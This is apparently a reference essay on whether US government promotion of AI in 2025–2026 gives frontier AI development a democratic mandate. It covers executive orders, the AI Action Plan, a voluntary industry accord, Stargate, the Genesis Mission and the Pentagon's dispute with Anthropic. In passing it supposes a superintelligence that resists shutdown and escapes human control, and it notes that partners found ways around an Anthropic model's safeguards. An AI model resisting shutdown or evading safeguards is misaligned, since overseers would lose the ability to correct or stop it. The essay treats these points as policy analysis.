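# Government promotion of the AI race and the question of democratic endorsement

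## What does it mean to say that government support gives AI a democratic mandate?

Many governments promote artificial intelligence (AI). They publish national strategies, pay for large computing projects, buy AI systems for their armed forces and praise the companies that build them. In a democracy, the people behind this support hold office because of elections, directly or indirectly. Someone who claims that this gives AI a democratic mandate is inferring that if an elected government backs AI, the public must back it too, and that the companies building the most powerful systems have the public's permission. The United States is the most important place to examine this inference because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build the strongest public models, are there.

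On September 22, 2026, President Donald Trump described AI as a race in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), adding that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill unlikely to pass and noted that Congress had done little so far to rein in the industry. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban. After the November midterm elections,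 Sanders was still asking Congress to act. Although an elected president has declared a race that the nation must win, no national legislature, including Congress, is known to have voted for or against building machines that surpass people.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. "Frontier AI" is a looser term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, because it also includes any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

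American officials use these terms in confusing ways. Trump also said at the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, so his remark about winning superintelligence may have been about AI of any kind. Since an executive order of September 29, federal agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" for ordinary AI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported the order and the vice president's praise that same day for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An official who endorses "Super Intelligence" may therefore be endorsing ordinary AI rather than superintelligence.

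### The argument for endorsement

The inference from government support to public permission has four premises and a conclusion. Each is tested separately later.

| Step | Later question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Voters elect the government. | Did voters choose the AI race at an election? Are AI strategies better authorized in parliamentary systems? |
| 2. The government promotes AI. | What has the US executive done to promote AI, and on whose authority? Do Stargate, the Genesis Mission and defense contracts show public authorization? |
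| 3. Promotion expresses approval. | What has Congress voted on, and what has it not? Can spending votes ratify a policy that was never put to a vote? |
| 4. Approval of AI covers frontier development. | Does official support for AI leadership cover superintelligence? |
| 5. Therefore the public has authorized frontier development. | What do opinion polls say about rapid AI development? Does public acquiescence amount to tacit consent? |

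The second premise is hardly in dispute, since the US AI Action Plan, a 2025 White House strategy, is enough to establish it. The third is ambiguous because it does not specify whose approval it means. If it means the government's, the premise is close to a truism, but the argument then needs a further step, roughly that the public has authorized whatever an elected government approves.

A defender can answer that this is how representative democracy works. Voters cannot decide everything, so they elect people to decide for them, and those people have decided in favor of AI. This is partly right, since the election authorized the government to decide, but it is not evidence that the public chose this policy. If the same president had lawfully banned frontier development instead, the same election would have authorized the ban in the same sense.

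Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies unilaterally, without the consent of the people. Torres and those who see government support as democratic endorsement disagree about whether the public has consented, and they cannot make much progress until someone specifies what would count as consent.

### Legality, legitimacy and popularity

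An act is legal if the constitution or a statute gives someone the power to do it, and popular if most people like it. It is legitimate if the decision-maker had the moral right to decide and did so in a way that others have reason to accept. Acts often have one of these properties without another. A president may have full legal authority to order agencies to buy AI even when most voters would prefer that they didn't. A town's ban on data centers might be popular but exceed the town's legal powers.

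Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, traces much of the confusion about legitimacy to the different ways professions use the word. Lawyers call power legitimate when its holders acquired it and use it according to law. Philosophers ask whether the rules can be morally justified. Social scientists, following Max Weber, have mostly asked whether people *believe* their rulers to be legitimate. Beetham thinks Weber's influence was close to a disaster. He objects that if legitimacy were only a matter of belief, a government could become legitimate through a good publicity campaign, and poor public relations would explain why the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989.

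In Beetham's account, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, those rules can be justified by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and the ruled have shown by their actions that they consent to the particular power relation. Such actions include voting, swearing an oath and signing a contract. The motive does not matter much, since even a self-interested act of consent creates a commitment.

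A citizen who voted for Trump because of grocery prices helped make his presidency legitimate, even if that citizen dislikes AI. But the vote expressed consent to a relation between citizens and an officeholder, not to one between citizens and a company building a superintelligence, which was not on the ballot.

Legitimacy is also a weaker standard than justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for the philosopher John Rawls, institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. A finding either way on whether the public had authorized frontier AI would not settle whether building it is wise.

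### Permission beforehand and judgment afterwards

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes two functions of elections, authorization and accountability. Authorization is the process by which representatives obtain their office and the standing to act for others. Accountability is the ability of constituents to punish representatives for what they did in office, usually by voting them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats Pitkin's book as the common starting point in the field and notes that neither idea provides a standard for how well representatives behave between elections. The two ideas can only be used to assess whether officials hold their positions properly and whether voters can remove them.

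An election authorizes a person to hold an office, and it takes further argument to show that voters also approved a policy. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge's work could help make that argument. In her account, voters can select a representative who already wants what they want, and then spend less effort on supervision. If voters picked a president for his enthusiasm about AI, their choice would imply some approval of his AI policy. But Mansbridge's condition is that the representative still owes constituents an explanation, and sometimes a two-way discussion of whether they still agree.

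For most policies, voters' ability to judge the results afterwards makes up for much of the lack of permission beforehand. If a tariff does damage, they can vote out the government that imposed it, and the next government can repeal it. But Bernie Sanders said in a Senate speech that there was a real possibility that AI could escape human control and threaten the existence of humanity (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). If that is possible, however unlikely, the next election may come too late to undo the harm, so permission has to come first.

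### Participation and results

A government that lacks the public's permission may still defend a policy by its results. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) uses Abraham Lincoln's phrases to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Legitimacy is input-oriented when it rests on "government by the people", meaning that binding decisions come from what the people themselves want. It is output-oriented when it rests on "government for the people", meaning that decisions solve common problems and serve the common interest, with protections against the abuse of power. Trump's line about winning belongs mostly to the second kind, because his argument is that victory will be good for Americans, so the policy serves them whether or not anyone asked them about it.

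Relying on results has two problems. The results of a race to superintelligence are not yet known, and Scharpf (2003) argues in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that strength in either effectiveness or accountability does not fully make up for weakness in the other, even if some trade-off between them is unavoidable.

Scharpf adds that policies that interfere significantly with people's lives, liberty or property need stronger justification than policies that leave most people better off and hardly anyone worse. In Scharpf's example, the European Union dealt largely with trade barriers and product standards for decades, its member publics went along, and few people worried about a democratic deficit. The worry grew as the Union moved into security, employment and social policy. AI may be going the same way. According to Giella, voters in the November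 2026 midterms passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data center development, so the public no longer leaves at least one part of the AI build-out to specialists.

Scharpf's work also points to a limit that no American vote could remove. A decision that is legitimate in one country can affect people in another who had no say in it. When Germany's central bank set interest rates, for example, it also affected French workers. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Sanders thinks, or as valuable as Trump thinks, most of the people it affects will live outside the United States.

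### A five-part yardstick

None of these works provides a checklist for deciding whether a public has authorized a technology. The standard used here is this reference's own, built from those works with some help from recent writing on AI. It has five parts: a competent decision-maker, a specific object, adequate information, a real alternative, and the power to reverse. Few everyday laws would do well on all five, and they don't need to. A town can buy a snowplow without a referendum, for example. Following Scharpf, the standard should be stricter where more is at stake, and a policy can meet it to varying degrees. Some people deny that AI development needs any mandate, but that is a separate argument.

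Suppose a river town is considering replacing its ferry with a bridge. The decision has to come from the voters, or from a council that has the power to make it and answers to them. Beetham asks for a valid source of authority, and Scharpf observes that democracies generally reserve positive policy choices for elected officials. The construction firm cannot authorize the bridge, however openly it publishes its drawings. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, makes the same point about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the company's principles for its AI models. Abiri argues that publishing the document is a form of transparency, which "is not the same as democratic authorization".

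The decision also has to be about the bridge. The mayor may have won office by promising to get the town moving, and the council may pay for road repairs every spring. Both show support for transport, but neither is a decision to build a bridge across the river. Similarly, in Beetham's terms, consent has to attach to the particular power relation in question.

The townspeople also need to know the price and what the engineers' report says, including the pages about flooding. Scharpf thinks public debate does much to make decisions legitimate, but he doubts that election campaigns are a good place for it, since candidates are busy trying to win. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists related conditions for public rule-making on AI: credible representation, materials that anyone can review, and a duty on institutions to consider the public's proposals and either adopt them or justify departing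 from them. Legislators may also lack information. In *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, Oliphant (2026) wrote that new models had at times arrived so fast that the average member of Congress likely had little idea what was going on. If so, even a vote in Congress on superintelligence could be poorly informed.

Government support gives AI a democratic mandate only if voters can say no and their refusal would change something. If the main decision has already been made and voters can choose only the details, they haven't consented to that decision. Beetham notes that in individualist societies people expect consent to involve a choice between alternatives. Describing AI development as a race makes this condition harder to meet, because a race has winners and losers and leaves out the option of agreeing with the rival to slow down. Sanders has urged Trump to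 seek limits on AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence. It is uncertain whether China would agree, but if one side never explores that option, its voters can't be said to have rejected it.

Finally, the town must be able to change its mind. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes the consent of the governed as a continuing process that includes the ability to revoke consent. Scharpf finds the same safeguard behind independent central banks and regulators. They make policy without facing voters, but a legislature can reverse their choices or end their independence by ordinary law. The town can cancel the contract, close the bridge or, at great expense, pull it down. A superintelligence that resisted shutdown would leave its makers and their government with none of these options, so the public must have opportunities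 to stop such a project before it is completed.

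## What has the US executive done to promote AI, and on whose authority?

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has promoted AI through executive orders, a national plan, a pact with company executives and a task force. Congress enacted none of them. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the administration's main acts of 2025 as the removal of President Joe Biden's AI policies, the AI Action Plan and two executive orders. A president can do all of these things alone, so they are better evidence that the government supports AI than that anyone else agreed to it.

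### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A typical example is Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed on January 23, 2025. He declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave White House aides 180 days to write a plan for doing so. Congress had no part in the process, which required the aides to coordinate with the budget director and any agency heads they thought relevant, then submit the plan to the president.

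Trump cited only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" as his authority, without naming a statute. He hardly needed one, since the head of the executive branch can tell his own staff to write a plan. But the order's closing clauses show the limits of this kind of power. Agencies must follow existing law and act "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means they can spend only what Congress has already provided. Nobody can go to court to enforce the order against the government.

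Private companies are outside the executive branch, so a president needs a power from the Constitution or Congress to command them. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1952, when it blocked President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills by executive order. Congress has delegated many such powers. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, Biden used one from the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government.

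Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Order 14148, which also rescinded many other actions. In July 2025 he revoked an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed during his last week as president. Neither revocation required a vote in Congress.

Seventeen months after scrapping Biden's government review of advanced models, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary version (PPC Land, 2026). In less than three years, two presidents had introduced federal review of frontier models, abolished it and brought back a weaker form, each time by executive order. For these orders to reflect public decisions, the public would have had to change its mind twice, the second time without a presidential election in between.

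Easy revocation has a democratic advantage, because voters who dislike an order can elect a president who will cancel it. However, cancelling the order does not remove the data centers that companies built or the models they released in the meantime.

### Ten thousand comments on a plan to win

The White House released America's AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered, in July 2025. He signed three more executive orders along with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*. The 28-page plan has sections on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. It has no legal force of its own and consists largely of recommendations to federal agencies.

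This act involved more public consultation than any other covered here. The administration asked for advice and received more than 10,000 responses. Carvao (2025) called the exercise unprecedented and described the respondents as tech giants, startups, venture capitalists, academics, nonprofit leaders and everyday citizens. The range is wide, but the respondents chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of the population. A company with a policy department can also usually write a more effective comment than a citizen working alone. The number of responses is not evidence of what most commenters wanted, let alone most Americans.

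Copyright is one test of whether the plan reflected what people asked for. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), Judy Wang and Nicol Turner Lee observed that major technology companies had persistently asked for clarity about training AI on copyrighted material. The plan left the subject out, so it set no policy, but Trump said in his speech at the launch that paying for everything used in training was "not doable". Wang and Turner Lee considered this a major win for the companies, on a position that artists, authors and publishers widely oppose.

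The law generally requires federal agencies to respond to significant comments when they write binding regulations. The White House had no such duty for a strategy, although *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* treats a duty to respond as a condition of legitimate rule-making.

Even more important, Trump had already made global dominance the goal in Order 14179 before the aides began their work. Commenters could advise the government on how to win the race or object to racing at all, but the aides' instructions were to produce a plan for dominance. By the standard set out earlier, the public could provide information but had no real alternative to choose.

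The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, later checked what had become of the plan's 103 recommendations. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) gives the position as of August 27, 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 |
| Partially implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

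The Wilson Center regards this as significant progress, and for one year it probably is. But most of the evidence is guidance, requests for information, task forces, site selections and similar steps. For example, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its program for exporting American AI but had not publicly named any priority packages. The Energy Department had selected four federal sites for a first round of data center projects, but the auditors found no completed data center they could attribute to the plan.

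In the audit, agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something, and worse on those that required construction, new money or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. The Wilson Center concluded that unilateral executive action would not be enough for much of the remaining work, and that Congress could supply lasting authority and funds. The plan therefore depends partly on Congress, which did not write or adopt it. For nearly a third of the recommendations, voters could not find out from public sources whether the administration had done what it proposed.

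Raj Korpan, another contributor to the Brookings collection, pointed out that the plan relies heavily on the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research. He wrote that the administration had meanwhile canceled more than 1,600 of the foundation's active grants and was illegally withholding billions of dollars that Congress had authorized. If he is right about the money, the executive was overriding Congress on how to fund AI research while promoting it.

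### The order against state laws

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed withholding federal AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules, but promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Five months later, in December 2025, Trump went further with Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025). He told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The secretary of commerce had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and then had to make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their grants.

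Trump cited the same general authority as before, but also particular statutes. One of them, the Federal Trade Commission Act, prohibits deceptive business practices. Trump asked the commission to explain when that prohibition displaces state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. He was trying to base a new policy on an old statute that Congress had not written with AI in mind.

The president also asked Congress for a national standard, and his order says that the administration "must act with the Congress" to create it. The order presents the lawsuits and funding conditions as measures to use until that happens. The Senate had already declined to block state AI laws in July 2025, when it removed a moratorium on them from a larger bill.

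The order gave the secretary of commerce, an appointee, the job of deciding which laws passed by elected state legislators were onerous. The secretary had to consult four White House advisers but did not have to consult a governor, a state legislator or the public.

Trump's position has a democratic argument in its favor. He complained that companies, particularly startups, struggle to comply with 50 sets of rules, and that some states try to regulate beyond their borders. A Colorado law may change the product a company sells in Ohio, where nobody voted for Colorado's legislature, while the president answers to voters in both states. Trump also limited the effort, instructing his aides not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

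This is a good argument for a national law, and the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. But an executive order is not a statute, so Trump had to use lawsuits, grant conditions and requests to regulators. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, had voted on a specific AI bill. Anyone who infers public approval of AI from the acts of elected officials has to count those who restricted it, including these legislators, as well as those who promoted it.

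### Early access by request

By June 2026 the administration was worried about new models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. On June 2 Trump signed Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He directed agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

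Consultation on the order seems to have taken place mostly inside the White House. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access to Advanced AI* described several weeks of internal deliberation and an earlier version that Trump dropped. He signed the final version without a public ceremony. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should continue to develop through "democratic institutions".

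Trump again cited only his general authority, and the executive order had clear limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relies on existing appropriations. The Treasury Department had to lead a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities but had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. The report also warned that the voluntary arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, and suggested that Congress might consider whether to keep this approach or require testing before release.

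Trump's Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory system of licensing, preclearance or permits. The government may get to see a model early, but the company still decides whether to release it. The order is therefore a poor candidate for public authorization of frontier AI, because a permit is meaningful only if the official who grants it could also refuse it.

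### A pact with six companies

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, after a lunch with technology executives. The accord isn't an order, a regulation or a law. The six companies that signed it are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a page of text and a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to monitor them with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole system.

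Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

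Congress did not take an active role. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had said two weeks earlier that members should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He had urged Trump for weeks to hold the lunch, and he attended it. Afterwards he said that consensus in Congress had been "elusive" (Turton, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*). On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI safety board with enforceable standards, but a single objection, from Senator Ted Cruz, blocked it (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

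Trump said of the Accord, "It's almost like a constitution, in a way," and added that "the biggest people in the world signed that, and I signed it as president," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. A democratic constitution usually draws its standing from the people who live under it, often through a ratifying vote, but the public was not a party to the Accord, which was signed by a president and six companies. In Beetham's terms, signing an agreement shows consent, but only by those who sign. The Accord is therefore decent evidence that six companies have accepted certain duties and that Trump approves.

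The Accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations. Until then, it states, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." This wording makes companies responsible for safety and presupposes that they will keep developing the technology.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. Its job is to coordinate federal AI work of every kind so that America keeps its lead. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four members: Clayton, who leads it; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump promised outreach to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as to AI companies, but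 he announced the goal of staying ahead before any of it took place.

Trump did not specify what powers the group would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). He doesn't need Congress's approval to make his own officials work together, and they can use the powers their agencies already have. The Senate had held a confirmation hearing for Clayton in July, but that was for the job of intelligence director.

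### Speaking for the nation

One could still argue that none of this needed Congress, because an elected president speaks for the nation and is an obvious person to state any national position on AI. Voters in every state help choose the president and vice president, while each member of Congress answers to a single state or district. A president can also act quickly. Johnson told reporters that much of what congressional working groups had produced on AI in 2024 was already obsolete, and that only Trump could have brought all those executives together.

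The argument is strongest in foreign affairs, where other governments want to deal with one counterpart. In June 2026, for example, the United States hosted a summit at which 35 countries signed a statement on the opportunities of AI. Even in foreign affairs, though, speaking for the country is different from committing it. A president can negotiate a treaty, but two-thirds of the senators voting must consent to it. At home, a president can propose a law or a budget, but Congress can reject it.

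Trump's AI orders were instructions to his own officials, so they had no second stage of this kind and, for that purpose, didn't need one. The mayor of the river town can properly tell the planning office to process the bridge company's paperwork quickly, but the town still hasn't decided whether it wants a bridge.

The frontier companies were building their models before Trump returned to office, and no federal law required them to ask permission. A defender could argue that Trump might have stopped them, so letting them continue was a decision. This is partly right, because a president can restrict a particular model when a statute provides the means. In June 2026, according to the Wilson Center, the administration used a temporary export control to limit access to an Anthropic model for people who were not "US persons", after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.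 Whether any existing statute would let Trump halt frontier development across the industry is untested. If none does, only Congress could give the government the power to refuse, and Trump's support cannot substitute for a decision he had no authority to make.

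## Do Stargate, the Genesis Mission and defense contracts show public authorization?

Since returning to office, Trump has announced Stargate, a $500 billion construction project that belongs to private companies, and created the Genesis Mission, a federal science program. The Pentagon has also bought AI from the leading developers. These projects and contracts look like firmer evidence of a national commitment to AI than executive orders do, because they take land and large sums of money. They are separate efforts, though someone following the news could easily mistake them for a single national one.

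| | Stargate | Genesis Mission | Pentagon AI contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The companies | The president and federal agencies | Defense officials and the developer, who have to agree on terms |
| Who pays | Private investors and lenders | Taxpayers, through agency budgets | Taxpayers, through the defense budget |
| Who owns the result | The companies | The government runs the platform; agreements with partners settle who owns inventions | The developer keeps its model, and the Pentagon gets the use of it |
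| Who can stop it | The companies, their lenders, and officials who control permits or land | The president, or Congress by withholding money | Either side, or Congress |

### A private project announced at the White House

Trump introduced Stargate on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate was a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The US government was not an investor. Nover pointed out in *What Stargate means for Donald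 Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* that the venture is privately funded, although Trump heralded it from the White House.

The executives were open about what they hoped to build. OpenAI's announcement singled out AGI as an aim, and Son told the White House audience that AGI was coming very soon and that superintelligence would follow. In the official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Trump replies "Fantastic." He then asked Altman about curing diseases. Trump publicly complimented the project minutes after Son had predicted superintelligence, which is about as close as Stargate comes to official approval of the goal itself.

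By late 2026 the companies had built a small part of what they announced. The research group Epoch AI tracks the sites with satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. In April, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity in total, comparable to New York City's peak electricity demand. Only the campus in Abilene, Texas, was operating. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by November 1. It puts the cost of the campus at $31.2 billion, about 6 percent of $500 billion, though the companies have also spent money on unfinished sites. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, a second Texas campus still had no computing power online in July.

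The government has contributed mainly land, permits and diplomacy. At the launch Trump promised "emergency declarations" to help the companies generate their own electricity, and in July 2025 he signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers. The clearest example of federal help is a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI did not announce this campus under the Stargate name, but SoftBank and Nvidia are again among its partners. In March the Department of Energy (2026) announced it was leasing federal land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company. A trade and investment agreement with Japan is supposed to provide $33.3 billion for gas-fired power.

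In August OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for data centers that SB Energy will build, own and operate on both private land and the federal site. OpenAI (2026) thanked the Trump administration for its leadership in redeveloping the site and gave "frontier training" as one reason for wanting the capacity.

Both the Biden and Trump administrations sought to offer federal land to AI companies. The infrastructure order that Biden signed in his last week in office, and that Trump revoked, provided for leasing Defense and Energy department sites for very large data centers, as Just Security noted. Trump's Energy Department listed 16 federal sites where it could invite technology companies to build. The Ohio plant was on the list, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.

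The Ohio lease is better evidence of authorization than the White House ceremony because the Energy Department could have refused it. Officials with control over public land let companies use it for a campus where OpenAI plans to train frontier models. But they were deciding what to do with an old uranium site, not whether companies should develop such models.

State and local officials have some of the strongest powers to stop parts of Stargate, although none of them spoke at the launch. In November 2026, Texas approved a plant of 620 gas engines to power the Stargate campus in Shackelford County. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa said during her campaign that she would pause all data center permits until new guardrails were in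 place. In Ohio, where SoftBank is developing another Stargate site, the village of Lordstown has banned future data centers.

### A Manhattan Project for science

Trump created the Genesis Mission through Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. In the order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces in full, he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The Energy Department must combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models on a single platform. Researchers would use it to train models on scientific data and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

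The Manhattan Project is an odd precedent for public authorization, because Congress funded it without most members knowing what the money was for.

In the Genesis Mission order, as in his other orders, Trump could tell agencies to reorganize their existing resources but could not give them new ones. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times in the order, attached to tasks such as demonstrating the platform, holding prize competitions and setting up fellowships. The closing provisions apply nearly the same condition to the whole order. Congress has separately voted money for Genesis, which is better evidence of authorization than the order.

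Congress has little other role in the order. The energy secretary must report every year to the president, rather than to Congress, on the mission's results, its partnerships with companies and any new legal powers it needs. Trump also left open who would own what the mission produces, including whether a drug discovered on the platform would belong to the public or a company. He told the secretary to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets for work with outside partners, and to structure those partnerships to "maximize public benefit".

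In July 2026 the administration announced a large expansion of the Genesis Mission. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 agencies would contribute research awards, funding opportunities, data and facilities, and the Energy Department had selected 278 projects. The $5 billion is the total that agencies committed, not a sum that Congress voted for this purpose. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in the announcement that Trump "has mandated" that the United States be the dominant global leader in AI. Michael was referring to an instruction from the president, not a democratic mandate from voters.

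Many of the Genesis Mission's aims would be popular almost anywhere. Agencies plan to look for the causes of chronic disease and childhood cancer, detect illness earlier in veterans, improve electricity grid planning and search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. Other projects are military, including one to speed up the design and testing of components for conventional and nuclear weapons.

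Using AI for science is a much narrower purpose than building superintelligence. A model that predicts the behavior of an electricity grid doesn't have to surpass people in nearly every field, and a voter can support research on childhood cancer and still oppose superintelligence. The two purposes do overlap in places. One project pairs frontier AI with data from chip fabrication to design better microelectronics, partly for AI computing, and better chips would also help frontier developers. Trump also wrote in the order that the mission should achieve a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". Still, the agencies have approved scientific and military projects, most of which could succeed without superintelligence.

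### The Pentagon buys from Anthropic, then blacklists it

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each allows the government to spend up to $200 million, though it may spend much less. AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) dates Anthropic's contract to July. Together the contracts allow at most $800 million, which is under 3 percent of the estimated cost of the Abilene campus, so this money could not have paid for much frontier development. The military was buying access to a technology that companies were already building. It had started using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

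Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later. On February 27 Trump posted an instruction for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

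The government had a democratic argument for its position, since nobody elected Anthropic and most people would not want a private supplier to decide how the armed forces operate. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not a tech company, according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful uses of it.

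This is a good reason to let public officials set the limits, but it doesn't settle which officials should. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). A rule allowing "any lawful use" leaves the limits to Congress where Congress has passed a law, and to the Pentagon where it hasn't. Citizens might well want a say on autonomous weapons and on being surveilled, and neither Anthropic's terms of service nor Hegseth's directive gave them one.

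Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Federal district court, Northern California | Blocked the government's actions while the case continued |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | Federal district court, Northern California | Set aside the designation before it |
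| September 25 | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |

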